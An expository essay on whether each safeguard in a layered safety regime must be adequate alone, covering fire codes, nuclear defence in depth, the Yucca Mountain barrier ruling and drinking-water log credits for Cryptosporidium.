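# Whether Each Required Safeguard in a Layered Regulatory Regime Must Be Adequate on Its Own

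## What it means for a safeguard to be adequate on its own

Safety law often requires several measures against one harm. A nuclear power station, for example, needs emergency cooling, a leak-tight containment structure and a plan for the people who live nearby. Each of these measures, whether a piece of equipment or a procedure, is a *safeguard*, and a set of rules that requires several safeguards against the same harm is a *layered regime*. Engineers call the practice behind such regimes *defence in depth*, which means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not lead to harm. According to Drouin's *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, the idea goes back to the trench warfare of the First World War, and nuclear engineers took it up in the 1950s.

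A company may object to paying for a safeguard that would not prevent the harm by itself. Neighbours of a plant may object that one of its barriers would not hold if the others failed. Both objectors assume that each required safeguard must achieve the regime's aim without help from the rest. It might instead be enough that each one contributes, or that the whole set is adequate. Courts and regulators have had to choose among these standards in disputes over nuclear waste, drinking water and trade. The AI laws of 2025 and 2026 raise the same problem because they require several safeguards from the same developer.

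### A building with alarms, sprinklers and fire doors

A small hotel might have smoke alarms, sprinklers and fire doors. The alarms wake the guests, the sprinklers control the fire, and the doors keep smoke out of the stairs while people leave. Each protects the guests in a different way.

England's Building Regulations 2010 set separate requirements for warning and escape, wall and ceiling linings, fire spread through the structure, fire spread outside the building, and access for the fire service. According to *Approved Document B Volume 2* (2019), the government's guidance on these requirements for buildings other than dwellings, building work must meet every requirement that is relevant. An owner may ask the body that checks the work to agree to a different way of meeting a requirement, but may not drop the requirement because the rest of the building is very good.

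Of the hotel's three safeguards, sprinklers have perhaps the most impressive figures. In US home fires from 2017 to 2021, according to Pennsylvania's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners*, sprinklers operated in 95% of the fires large enough to activate them and controlled 98% of the fires in which they operated, or 93% overall. The death rate was 89% lower in fires with sprinklers present. The injury rate was only 31% lower because, according to NFPA Journal (2024), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, many people were hurt in fires too small to set off the sprinklers or while fighting the fire themselves in its first moments. Some of the gap may come from other differences between homes with and without sprinklers. Even so, sprinklers seem to reduce risk a great deal while leaving some *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the safeguards have taken effect.

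### Four tests for a single safeguard

Are the hotel's sprinklers adequate on their own? That depends on which of four tests the person asking has in mind.

The most demanding reading is *standalone sufficiency*, which requires a safeguard to achieve the regime's aim with every other safeguard absent. Suppose the aim is to halve the deaths that hotel fires would otherwise cause. If the figures for homes carry over to hotels, sprinklers pass this test even without alarms or doors. But they could fail a test of whether they work independently of the other safeguards. If the sprinkler pump and the alarm panel draw power from one switchboard, a fire there disables both. Such fires may be rare enough that the sprinklers still halve the deaths, but the shared power supply plainly matters.

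*Minimum performance* is a weaker standard than standalone sufficiency. Each safeguard must reach a set level of its own, but it takes all of them together to meet the aim. If the rules require a fire door to hold back flames for thirty minutes, a door that does so passes. It still falls far short of standalone sufficiency, because it can't wake anyone or put out the fire. The level normally describes the safeguard's own job, such as minutes of resistance or the loudness of an alarm, not deaths. It need not be a number. The English requirement on linings, for example, is that they "adequately resist" the spread of flame.

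The switchboard example illustrates the test of *independence*. A safeguard must work whether or not the others have failed, and must not fail for the same reason. A battery alarm in each bedroom passes because it will sound whatever happens to the mains, the pump or the doors, though it still fails minimum performance if it is too quiet to wake a heavy sleeper. Engineers use the word more narrowly. Drouin, who worked on risk analysis at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses pumps to explain that redundancy means having several, independence means giving each its own pipes and compartment, and diversity means driving some by motor and some by steam. Two identical motor pumps in separate rooms are independent in her sense, but a manufacturing fault could still stop both, so the test as defined here also requires some of what she calls diversity.

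A *common-cause failure* is a single event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once, and the standard example is the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) describes how the earthquake cut all six off-site power lines and the tsunami then took out all but one of the on-site emergency alternating-current supplies, along with access to the heat sink. The same booklet quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) principle that the "independent effectiveness" of the levels of defence is a necessary element of defence in depth. Independent effectiveness is different from standalone sufficiency because the levels have different objectives. The first is to prevent failures, and the fifth, off-site emergency response, is to limit the consequences after a large release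 has already happened. Under the principle, an evacuation plan should work even when every earlier level has failed, but it doesn't have to keep the reactor core intact. The IAEA's design standard weakens the requirement further, calling for independence only "as far as is practicable".

The fourth test is *contribution*: a safeguard must make some real difference to the aim, given the others. Hotels often hold their corridor fire doors open with magnets that release when the alarm sounds. Such a door contributes because it blocks smoke when the alarm works, but it fails independence because it stays open if the detectors miss the fire. Whether a safeguard contributes depends on which others are in place. A second sprinkler system fed from the same tank as the first might be strong enough to achieve the aim alone, and so pass standalone sufficiency, while adding almost nothing to the safety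 of a building that already has the first. The four tests therefore cannot be ranked from strict to lax, since a safeguard that passes the most demanding one may still fail the one that looks easiest.

### Two rules for the whole set

A regime can also regulate its safeguards as a set, without requiring any one of them to reach a given level. A *total-system standard* limits the risk left by all the safeguards together. A *no-sole-reliance rule* forbids relying on a single safeguard for safety, however strong it is. A hotel with superb sprinklers and nothing else might meet a total-system standard, but it would break a no-sole-reliance rule. A hotel with a faint alarm, leaky sprinklers and warped doors would comply with a no-sole-reliance rule but fail a total-system standard, because its safeguards together still leave it dangerous.

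Regulators can combine a limit on the whole with minimums for the parts. *A System for Fire Safety Evaluation of Health Care Facilities* (Nelson and Shibe, 1978) divided hospitals and nursing homes into zones and gave each zone a risk score based on the number of patients, their mobility and age, the ratio of patients to attendants and the height above the street. The total score for the zone's fire-safety features had to equal or exceed its risk score, so a hospital that lacked one feature could make up for it with another. But the scores for containing the fire, extinguishing it and moving people to safety each had to reach a minimum, so a very good sprinkler system could not make up for the lack of a way out. Regulators in other fields could copy this compromise, which set minimums for the three functions and not for individual devices.

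Nelson and Shibe admitted that technical data only partly supported their scores and that panels of experts had filled the gaps with judgment. Their benchmark was the fire code then in force, the Life Safety Code of 1973, which did not state how much safety it provided, so they had to infer a total from its parts. Anyone who wants to replace a list of required safeguards with one overall limit is likely to face the same difficulty.

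The no-sole-reliance rule appears in fire codes. ISO Services' *The Life Safety Code* (2005), a summary of the American code, states that safety to life "should not depend solely upon any single safeguard". An ordinance of the City of Harrisburg, in Pennsylvania, calls for adequate exits "without dependence on any single safeguard". The rule forbids relying on one safeguard alone, but it does not imply that each safeguard must be sufficient on its own. The hotel could satisfy it with three safeguards, none of which would be enough alone.

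On a stronger reading of the rule, if any one safeguard fails, the others together must still be enough. With exactly two safeguards, this means each must be sufficient on its own. With three, it means only that each pair must be sufficient. The Harrisburg wording slightly supports the stronger reading, while the word "solely" supports the weaker one. An argument from "no single safeguard" to "each must be enough" needs both the stronger reading and a regime with only two layers.

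*NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) reported that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission unveiled Part 53, a new licensing rule for advanced reactors, on 25 March 2026. The rule's text in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, bars a safety analysis from relying exclusively on a single design feature, human action or programmatic control, "no matter how robust". Another provision requires design features that meet the safety criteria "when combined with" human actions and programmatic controls. Together, the provisions forbid sole reliance on one safeguard and expressly allow safeguards to succeed in combination, but neither requires any safeguard to succeed alone.

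However, the ban does not cover *design-basis accidents*, a class of serious accidents that an applicant must analyse under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For these, the applicant may count only equipment classed as safety-related and certain human actions, and must show that a person at the edge of the site's exclusion area would receive no more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) of radiation in any two hours. This comes close to requiring safeguards to be sufficient on their own, but the requirement applies to them as a group rather than to each one.

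Not everyone accepts that a total-system standard also needs limits on single features. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* treats these limits as a leftover from older reactor designs, and would base defence in depth on measured uncertainty and risk. The NRC's text gives uncertainty as the reason for the extra layers, so the disagreement is partly about how far anyone can trust those measurements. The term "defence in depth" does little to settle it, since *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that people have not always used or defined the term consistently.

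### Whether the rule is lawful and whether the firm complies

Two disputes sound alike but need different answers. In the first, someone challenges a rule because it addresses only part of a problem. Suppose a fire authority orders every hotel to fit smoke alarms and does nothing else that year. The hoteliers sue, arguing that alarms alone cannot stop guests from dying. The court will ask whether the statute that gave the authority its powers lets it tackle part of a problem.

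The second dispute is about whether someone has complied with a rule that nobody challenges. For example, an inspector may notice that a hotel's fire doors would save no one if the alarms and the sprinklers both failed. To decide whether the hotelier has broken the law, the inspector compares the doors with the requirement for doors. If the requirement is thirty minutes of fire resistance, a thirty-minute door complies, whatever would happen without the alarms.

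Whether a rule is lawful and whether a hotelier must comply with it in full are largely separate questions. A rule that does only part of the job can be lawful and still require the hotelier to do all of that part. Some cases combine the two questions. In the litigation over Yucca Mountain, the proposed American repository for nuclear waste, the challengers attacked a regulation because it set no minimum for each barrier that the operator would build or rely on.

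The legislature can write the test of adequacy into the statute, but it often leaves the matter open. The agency can then set the test by regulation, and where the regulation is vague, the firm makes the first judgment and an inspector the second. In England, the Building Regulations are made under the Building Act 1984. Designers, builders and owners must decide whether the official guidance is good enough for their building, since following it does not guarantee compliance. A building control body checks the work, and the local authority may prosecute in the magistrates' court. American reactor firms have more say in the test under Part 53, where the applicant proposes the measures of overall risk and the NRC decides whether the objectives attached to them are acceptable.

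Courts seldom ask what they would have decided themselves. The *standard of review* determines how closely a court examines a decision of a legislature or an agency. Under *arbitrary-and-capricious review*, which American courts apply to most agency rules, the court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence. Under *proportionality*, common in European courts, the court asks whether a measure is suited to a legitimate aim, goes no further than the aim requires and imposes a burden in keeping with the benefit. The alarms-only order would probably survive arbitrary-and-capricious review if the authority explained why it had started with alarms. The hoteliers would have more grounds to object under proportionality. The requirement that a measure be suited to its aim is close to the contribution test, and the requirement that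 it go no further than necessary would let them argue that existing safeguards already achieve the aim. Under either standard, a court that upholds the order has not found that alarms are adequate on their own, and citing the judgment for that would be a mistake.

### "Reduce" and "prevent"

None of the tests can be applied until someone has stated the aim. Sprinklers easily pass standalone sufficiency if the aim is to *reduce* deaths from fire, but they fail if the aim is to *prevent* them, because about 7% of the fires large enough to activate sprinklers are not controlled. Any other device in the building would fail too. Standalone sufficiency is impossible to satisfy if "prevent" is read literally, and a litigant who wants to strike down a safeguard has an incentive to read it that way.

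Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on which harm the standard names, as well as what it requires be done about that harm. Based on the figures for homes, the same sprinklers would meet a target of halving deaths but miss a target of halving injuries.

Drafters of fire rules have mostly avoided absolute terms. Nelson and Shibe called the prevention of all deaths, injuries and losses the "ideal goal", but said that building codes aim at a minimum acceptable level of safety, at a cost that society is able and willing to bear. The English requirement on linings aims "to inhibit" the spread of fire, which the government interprets in its guidance to mean that linings should make only a limited contribution to the fire's growth. Linings can achieve that by themselves, but they fall far short of the aim of the fire rules as a whole, because they cannot by themselves keep the guests alive. A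 court that has to apply standalone sufficiency must therefore first decide which of the two aims the legislature meant.

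## A minimum for every barrier or one standard for the whole: the Yucca Mountain ruling

In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, considered whether a law that requires several barriers also requires each one to meet its own standard. The barriers were meant to protect the people of Nevada from up to 70,000 metric tons of nuclear waste that the federal government planned to bury under Yucca Mountain. Three judges upheld a licensing rule that limited the radiation escaping from the whole repository but set no minimum for any single barrier. They did so partly because courts then deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, which leaves open how much of the ruling would stand without that deference.

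### The metal and the rock

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress divided responsibility for burying the country's nuclear waste among three agencies. The Department of Energy would choose a site, then design and run the repository, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would set the radiation standards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would decide whether to grant a licence. Section 121 of the Act required the Commission's licensing criteria to provide for "the use of a system of multiple barriers", but Congress did not specify there how much each barrier had to contribute.

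Congress ended the search for a site in 1987 by directing the Department to study only Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. In 1992 it ordered the EPA to write a radiation standard for that one site, based on the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, and the Commission to make its own criteria consistent with that standard.

The planned repository had both engineered and natural barriers. The engineered barriers were metal waste packages under drip shields, placed in more than fifty tunnels. The natural barrier was the mountain. Rain would have to seep through 1,000 feet of rock to reach the waste, and radioactive particles would have to pass through another 1,000 feet to reach the groundwater.

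The metal waste packages and the rock around them protect people over different lengths of time. The designers expected the packages to leak or fail thousands of years from now, but neptunium-237, one of the substances in the waste, has a half-life of more than two million years. A repository that relies almost entirely on its packages might therefore protect the next few hundred generations very well and later ones badly.

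### From three limits to one

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first technical criteria for repositories in June 1983, as Part 60 of its regulations. It had considered either making the EPA's overall standard the only measure of success or adding a minimum for each major element of the repository. According to its *State of Nevada; Denial of a Petition for Rulemaking*, published in 2003, the Commission believed in 1983 that the law allowed either approach. It chose to add the minimums because nobody could then predict with much certainty how rock or metal would behave over thousands of years. With minimums in place, the rock and the waste packages could each make up for mistakes about the other.

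Section 60.113 of the rule contained three main figures:

- The waste packages had to contain the waste almost completely for a period that the Commission would fix, somewhere between 300 and 1,000 years after the repository closed.
- After that period, the engineered barriers could release each year no more than one part in 100,000 of any radionuclide (a radioactive form of an element), counted against the amount still present 1,000 years after closure. Radionuclides that made up a trivial share of the release were exempt.
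- Groundwater had to take at least 1,000 years to travel from the rock disturbed by the repository to the accessible environment, by the fastest path that radionuclides were likely to follow. The figure described the site as it was before anyone put waste there.

The Commission could change any of these figures for a particular repository if the whole still met the overall standard.

These are minimum-performance requirements in the sense used earlier. None of them required a barrier to be sufficient on its own, since a package that lasts 1,000 years does not by itself protect anyone for 10,000. The release limit was still strict, because at one part in 100,000 a year, the engineered barriers would need at least 100,000 years to release all of a long-lived substance.

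In November 2001 the Commission issued Part 63, a separate rule for Yucca Mountain, and left out all three limits. The Department of Energy instead had to carry out a *performance assessment*, a set of linked computer models of the repository and its surroundings. The modellers begin with the features and events that could matter, such as seeping water, corrosion, earthquakes and volcanic activity, and must justify leaving any of them out. They give uncertain quantities a range of values and estimate how much radioactive material would escape and the dose to a hypothetical person living near the site. To obtain a licence, the Department had to show a "reasonable expectation" that this person would receive no more than 15 millirem (0.15 millisieverts) a year for 10,000 years.

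Part 63 still required both natural and engineered barriers. The Department had to identify the features it was counting on, describe how well each could isolate waste, and give the technical basis for that description. In the previous section's terms, Part 63 combined a total-system standard with a weak no-sole-reliance rule. When the Commission proposed the rule in 1999, it also said that each barrier must make "a definite contribution", which is close to the contribution test, but it never quantified "definite".

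The National Academy of Sciences had encouraged this change in a 1995 report that Congress had requested. An academy committee concluded that scientists could quantify the important physical and geological processes at Yucca Mountain well enough to assess the whole repository. It also warned that separate limits on the parts might lead to a worse overall design. The Commission cited both its own advisory committee on nuclear waste and the academy as critics of the Part 60 approach.

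### Must the rock do most of the work?

Nevada, Clark County and the City of Las Vegas challenged Part 63 in court. Their most ambitious claim was that the Act made the rock the primary barrier, so the Commission could not license a repository that relied mainly on metal barriers.

Nevada's argument had some support in the Act's text. Section 112 required the Energy Department to write guidelines for choosing sites, with detailed geological considerations as the "primary criteria". The Act defined a repository as a system for "permanent deep geologic disposal". Nevada also pointed out that the Department could find a site unsuitable, which would make little sense if good enough waste packages could make any site suitable.

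The drafting history, which Egan (2002) set out for Nevada in *Petition by the State of Nevada to Institute Rulemaking*, also helped the state's case. An early House bill, from 1980, relied mainly on engineered barriers because its sponsors assumed that industry would reprocess used fuel and remove the plutonium and other long-lived material. Later bills relied mainly on geology because it had become likely that the country would bury the fuel without reprocessing it. A House committee calculated that this waste would need isolation for roughly ten times plutonium-239's half-life of about 24,000 years, and its members did not expect a container to last that long.

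The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded, because section 112 covered how the Energy Department should choose a site, while section 121 covered how the Commission should grant a licence. The two duties had to be compatible but not identical. Congress could reasonably have the Department screen sites for their geology and the Commission judge the resulting design as a system. Since Congress wrote "primary" into one section and left it out of the other, the judges declined to add it. They gave little weight to an earlier decision in which another appeals court had described the rock as the main component of containment, because that case concerned the Safe Drinking Water Act.

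This is a good reading of the text, but it assumes that the Department screened the site properly. As Egan complained, the Department had replaced its siting guidelines for Yucca Mountain in 2001 with criteria that also judged the repository as a whole. The same ruling dismissed as moot nearly all of Nevada's objections to the site's selection. So the judges excused the Commission from requiring strong rock on the ground that the Department had already considered the rock, but they did not decide whether the Department had done so as the Act required.

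### Must each barrier meet its own standard?

In its other statutory claim, Nevada argued that even if no barrier had to be primary, the Commission had not required any barrier to give protection "substantially independent of the others". Without minimum standards for each barrier, the state said, the requirement of multiple barriers had lost its "vitality".

Nevada did not distinguish between minimum performance and independence in its claim. It never argued that the rock alone or the waste packages alone had to meet the radiation limit.

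The court rejected both parts. It held that section 121 does not require each type of barrier to provide a quantified amount of protection "or, indeed, independent protection". Congress had required a system of multiple barriers but left the details for the Commission to decide. A rule that required both natural and engineered barriers, and made the Department explain what each could do, was a permissible way to carry out the Act.

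Egan, arguing for Nevada, cited an Energy Department presentation of January 1999 in which the engineered barriers accounted for more than 99.7% of the repository's ability to isolate waste. If geology could supply the remaining 0.3% or less and still count as a barrier, he argued, then the mere existence of a second barrier satisfied the rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that its rule plainly required multiple barriers, and that it would judge the Department's design when the Department applied for a licence. This did not really answer his objection that the rule gave no figure by which to judge.

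The 99.7% figure is weaker evidence against the rock than it appears, though, because a barrier's share of the protection depends on what the other barriers are assumed to do. If the packages hold everything for 10,000 years, the rock's share over that period will be close to zero even if the rock is excellent. A better test of the rock is to run the model with the packages assumed to have failed. Nevada asked for this, proposing that every application include a case with the engineered barriers made ineffective, one by one and all together. The Commission refused to add the requirement, although it had said when it issued Part 63 that the assessment must cover a wide range of combinations of barrier performance. Nevada's position seems stronger, because its proposal would have tested the barriers without setting an arbitrary pass mark for each.

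### The Commission's reasons and Nevada's replies

Nevada also argued that, even if the Act allowed the Commission to drop the separate limits, doing so without a good explanation was arbitrary and capricious. An agency may change its policy, but it must acknowledge the change and give reasons for it. The Commission gave four main reasons, and Egan's 2002 petition contains a reply to each.

The Commission's first reason was that modelling had improved. In 1983, methods for estimating the performance of a whole repository were at an early stage, and the separate limits were meant to make up for that. The methods had since been developed for more than fifteen years, and the Commission had much more confidence in the estimates of performance and of their uncertainty. It therefore saw no need for "arbitrary, minimum performance standards" to build confidence.

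Egan replied that nuclear regulators had used quantitative risk assessment since the 1970s, and that most of the progress since then had been in computing power rather than method. He also claimed that, by the Energy Department's own figures, its long-term predictions were uncertain by up to a factor of 10,000. Nevada did not object to modelling the whole repository, but it wanted the separate limits as well.

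Some outside evidence supported Nevada's doubts. An international team reviewed the Department's assessment in 2002 and found it hard to see what the numerical results meant or which processes mattered most. The reviewers thought the Department had focused more on meeting the numerical limit than on explaining how the repository would behave. In the passages the Commission quoted, they recommended a better explanation of the system and did not ask for a return to the Part 60 limits.

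The second reason was cost. The Commission admitted that it had never derived the three limits from a dose or a level of risk. It had based them on general judgments about what scientists could calculate, so applying them at Yucca Mountain might cost a lot of money without making anyone safer.

This is a serious objection to the particular limits in Part 60. Suppose that at one site groundwater takes 900 years to reach the accessible environment, but the rock binds most of the radioactive material on the way. At another site the water takes 1,100 years and the rock binds none of the material. Only the second site meets the travel-time limit, though people living near the first might receive much smaller doses. The Commission could have waived the limit in such a case, but the limit is not a very good guide to safety if the safer site needs a waiver.

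Egan answered with a comparison to nuclear power stations, where a critical valve must be certified as safety-grade even if the calculated risk would be the same with an ordinary one. He wrote that some things are worth protecting with "belt and suspenders". The comparison shows that regulators sometimes require protection that doesn't lower the calculated risk, but not that a 1,000-year travel time is the right protection to require.

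Thirdly, the Commission wanted the Energy Department, as designer, to be free to rely more on some components than on others and to decide where to concentrate its study of the site. A fixed limit for one barrier might even lead to a worse result overall, if meeting it took effort that would have done more good elsewhere.

Nevada saw this freedom as the main problem. Egan described mid-1990s studies that found fast paths through the rock towards the water table and water entering the mountain at around 100 times the expected rate. He argued that the site would probably have failed the old rules and that the agencies then changed them. He added that nobody would let a power company remove a reactor's emergency cooling just because a risk study showed that the concrete containment alone would probably keep doses within the limits.

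The emergency-cooling example is a good argument for keeping a second barrier, and the ban on sole reliance in Part 53 shows that American regulators still accept that argument for reactors. But Part 63 also required a second barrier, so the example supports less than Nevada wanted. The history of the site is more troubling. A separate limit prevents a developer who gets unfavorable findings about one barrier from simply offsetting them with an optimistic estimate for another. Whether or not the agencies changed the rules for the reason Egan gave, Part 63 removed that protection after the site had produced such findings.

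The Commission's last reason was that it had intended the separate limits to be independent, easily determined checks on the repository, and experience had shown that they were neither. To estimate how long a package will last, an engineer has to know how much water will reach it, and that depends on the rock. The barriers share many sources of uncertainty with the whole system, so a mistake about water could make the estimates for the package, the groundwater and the overall dose wrong together. Passing three separate tests would then be much less reassuring than it appears.

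Egan's reply on this point is weak. He said that the Commission had called separate assessment "relatively easy" yet complained of its expense. But in the passage he quoted, the Commission wrote that it was relatively easy to *identify* the different barriers. It went on to say that nobody should treat their performance as truly independent.

Egan would have done better to reply that if the barriers can share a cause of failure, that is a reason to worry about the whole as well as the separate tests. Nevada could have accepted the Commission's premise and asked it to require evidence about shared failures, just as it asked for model runs without the packages. Part 60 would not have supplied that evidence either, since a minimum for each barrier does not make the barriers independent.

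The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Commission had recognised that it was changing course and had given a reasoned explanation, and it noted that judges are extremely deferential when an agency evaluates scientific data within its own expertise. The Commission easily met that test, but the court did not decide whether one standard for the whole is safer than a minimum for every part.

### Would a court read the Act the same way today?

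The two statutory holdings rested on *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court decision. Under *Chevron*, a court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question in dispute. If Congress had not, the court accepted the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have preferred another. The D.C. Circuit found that Congress had not addressed how much each barrier must do, so it decided only whether the Commission's answer was reasonable.

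In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous. The Court said that earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedent, so a challenger could not reopen the Yucca Mountain ruling just because it relied on *Chevron*. But a court interpreting similar words in another statute, or a court outside the D.C. Circuit interpreting the same words, would have to work out the best meaning for itself.

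A court today would very probably reach the same result on minimum standards. Section 121 does not mention a quantity, and Congress showed it could be more specific when it told the Energy Department which criteria were primary. In June 1983, less than six months after the Act became law, the Commission said it was free to set minimums or not. It then chose to set them, so it was not interpreting the statute to excuse a lax rule. Courts may also still give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted soon after enactment and has held consistently, as the Commission did here.

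Whether the barriers must be independent is a harder question. A judge might ask what specialists understood by "multiple barriers" when Congress borrowed the phrase. In 1980 the Energy Department told commenters on its environmental study that multiple barriers "are intended to act independently". That same year a Senate committee approved a bill under which regulators would have evaluated the natural and engineered barriers independently of each other, to guard against unexpected failures. This is the best historical evidence for Nevada's position, but *Chevron* allowed the court to avoid weighing it.

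It probably would not have changed the outcome. Section 121 as enacted omits the Senate committee's language about independence and uses the word "system", which suggests barriers working together. Intending barriers to act independently is also very different from requiring a regulator to prove that they do.

A challenger today might do better to argue only that every barrier must make a real contribution. The Act requires the *use* of multiple barriers, and it is hard to say that a design uses a barrier that does nothing. A judge who owed the Commission no deference could accept that argument and cite the Commission's own statement about "a definite contribution" in support. Part 63 might survive that reading, since the Commission could apply the test when it considered an application. But the Department would then have to show that the rock contributes, not just that it is present.

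The Commission could also rely on *Loper Bright*, which recognises that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, and that a court must then respect the agency's choice if it stays within the limits Congress set. Section 121 directs the Commission to write "technical requirements and criteria", which leaves it something to decide. But the phrase "as the Commission deems appropriate" in the same provision applies to restrictions on retrieving buried waste, not to the barriers. A careful challenger would ask why Congress did not apply it to both.

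The holding that the Commission had explained itself adequately rested on the rule that an agency must give reasons when it changes course, not on *Chevron*. The Supreme Court set out that rule in its 1983 *State Farm* decision, and *Loper Bright* did not change it. But if a court decided that the Act required a minimum for every barrier, the Commission's reasons for dropping the minimums would no longer matter.

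### The repository and the rules after 2004

Nevada did win one important point when the court struck down the 10,000-year limit on how long the repository had to meet the radiation standard. Congress had told the EPA to follow the National Academy of Sciences, and the academy had recommended a period long enough to include the time of greatest risk. *The Major Yucca Mountain Lawsuits*, a summary of the litigation, reports that Judge David Tatel asked at the hearing what could be more inconsistent with the academy's recommendation.

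This victory also gave Nevada some of the attention to geology that it had failed to get by relying on the words "multiple barriers". Over 10,000 years, strong packages might keep the calculated dose low almost by themselves. Over a much longer period, more of the packages will fail while the limit still applies, and the quality of the rock begins to affect whether the repository passes. The EPA revised its standard in 2008 and the Commission revised Part 63 in 2009. The revisions kept the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then until one million years.

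The Energy Department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010 and Congress stopped funding the project soon afterwards. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the Commission to resume its review with the money it had left. The Commission's staff reported in 2014 that the design met the requirements for the period after closure, including the requirement for multiple barriers. But in January 2015 they advised against authorising construction because the Department did not hold all the land and water rights it needed. The Commission has never authorised the repository, and the hearings on Nevada's objections have been suspended since 2011.

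When the Commission wrote Part 63, it kept Part 60 for any repository built anywhere other than Yucca Mountain. Egan thought this absurd because the stricter rule would apply only to repositories that might never exist. No one has yet applied for a licence under Part 60.

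## Adding up partial safeguards, and what shared failures do to the sum

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission judged the barriers at Yucca Mountain together, using computer models of the whole repository. Regulators of drinking water and imported fruit, and engineers at chemical plants, often judge safeguards together using much simpler arithmetic. They give each safeguard a figure for its effect, combine the figures and compare the result with a target. A safeguard can then count towards the target even if it could not meet the target alone. But the arithmetic assumes that the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, and the result can be badly wrong if they don't.

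### Log credits for drinking water

Cryptosporidium is a parasite that causes diarrhoea and can kill people with weak immune systems. It enters rivers and reservoirs in human and animal waste as *oocysts*, tiny hard-shelled bodies that survive ordinary chlorination. The EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2006) sets the current American treatment requirements for systems that draw on surface water.

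The rule measures treatment in *logs*. Each log is a tenfold reduction in the number of live oocysts, so 1 log removes or kills 90% of them, 2 logs 99% and 3 logs 99.9%. Half a log cuts the number by a factor of about three. When water passes through two stages, the fractions that survive each stage multiply, so the logs add. If a filter lets through one oocyst in 1,000 and ultraviolet light then leaves one in 100 of those alive, one in 100,000 survives both, which is 3 logs plus 2 logs, or 5 logs in total.

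How much treatment a plant needs depends on its source water. Under the eCFR's *Bin classification for filtered systems*, operators test the untreated water and use the average result to place the plant in one of four "bins". Operators with 48 or more samples average all of them, while those with 24 to 47 must use the average from the worst twelve months. The table gives the requirements for plants with conventional filtration, in which operators add a chemical that makes particles clump together, let the clumps settle and pass the water through a filter bed.

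| Class | Oocysts per litre of source water | Total treatment | Extra beyond conventional filtration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 1 | under 0.075 | 3 logs | none |
| Bin 2 | 0.075 to under 1 | 4 logs | 1 log |
| Bin 3 | 1 to under 3 | 5 logs | 2 logs |
| Bin 4 | 3 or more | 5.5 logs | 2.5 logs |

The 3 logs for conventional filtration are the difference between the 5.5 logs the strictest bin needs in total and the 2.5 a conventional plant in that bin must add. If every credit were accurate, the required totals would leave roughly 3 to 10 oocysts per 100,000 litres in the dirtiest water in each of the first three bins.

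Suppose a city takes its water from a river with 3 oocysts per litre, which puts it in Bin 4. Conventional filtration alone would leave about one oocyst in every 330 litres, while the required 5.5 logs would leave one in roughly 105,000 litres. The operator must make up the missing 2.5 logs from the sixteen options listed, with their credits, in the eCFR's *Microbial toolbox options for meeting Cryptosporidium treatment requirements*. A state-approved programme to control pollution in the river's catchment earns 0.5. Very clear combined water from the filters earns another 0.5, and holding each filter to a similar standard earns 0.5 more. Adding enough ultraviolet light for 1 log brings the total to 5.5.

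None of these measures comes near 5.5 logs, and three of the four additions are worth only a threefold reduction each. Conventional filtration falls short of the target by a factor of more than 300, but an operator who runs it properly has broken no filter rule. The regime sets minimum standards for individual measures as well as a required total. Filtration earns its 3 logs only if it fully complies with the separate filter rules, and each option on the list has conditions that the operator must keep meeting. A plant whose credits fall short of the required total in any month normally commits a violation.

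Operators in Bins 3 and 4 must get at least 1 log of the total extra treatment from bag filters, cartridge filters, bank filtration (drawing river water through sandy ground into wells), membranes, chlorine dioxide, ozone or ultraviolet light. Otherwise, an operator might reach the total without any strong additional treatment, by collecting up to six half-log credits for such things as catchment control, settling basins and clearer filter output. The restriction resembles the minimum scores that Nelson and Shibe set for each fire-safety function in hospitals.

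For systems with water clean enough to supply unfiltered, the rule comes closer to requiring each safeguard to be adequate on its own. These systems must use at least two disinfectants, and each must by itself achieve all the inactivation required for at least one of Cryptosporidium, Giardia (another parasite) and viruses. But the rule does not require a full backup against any of these germs. An operator can comply by using ultraviolet light for Cryptosporidium and chlorine for viruses. If the lamps fail, the chlorine still deals with the viruses but does very little about Cryptosporidium.

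Adding logs is accurate only if each stage removes the same share of oocysts regardless of what the other stages remove. An oocyst that passes through one filter because it is small may be more likely than average to pass through a similar filter behind it. The credits for bag and cartridge filters partly allow for this. One such filter can earn at most 2 logs, and two in series can earn at most 2.5, not 4. Testers must run the series as a unit and deduct half a log from the measured result as a safety factor. The rule also prevents some double counting, since an operator who samples the source water from wells after the river bank has filtered it cannot also claim credit for bank filtration.

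It does much less about equipment or chemicals that several stages share. Imagine a Bin 4 plant with conventional filtration (3 logs), a settling basin (0.5), a second filter stage (0.5), catchment control (0.5) and ultraviolet light (1). The basin gets its credit only if the plant doses coagulant continuously, and the second filter only if the plant adds coagulant before the first. If the dosing pump broke and the main filters fell to 1 log while the basin and the second filter achieved almost nothing, the plant would be left with 2.5 logs instead of 5.5, and a thousand times as many live oocysts would get through. The ultraviolet light would probably keep most of its effect because it does not need the coagulant, so the restriction on where the extra logs come from also gives some protection against a shared failure.

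### Two measures that act independently

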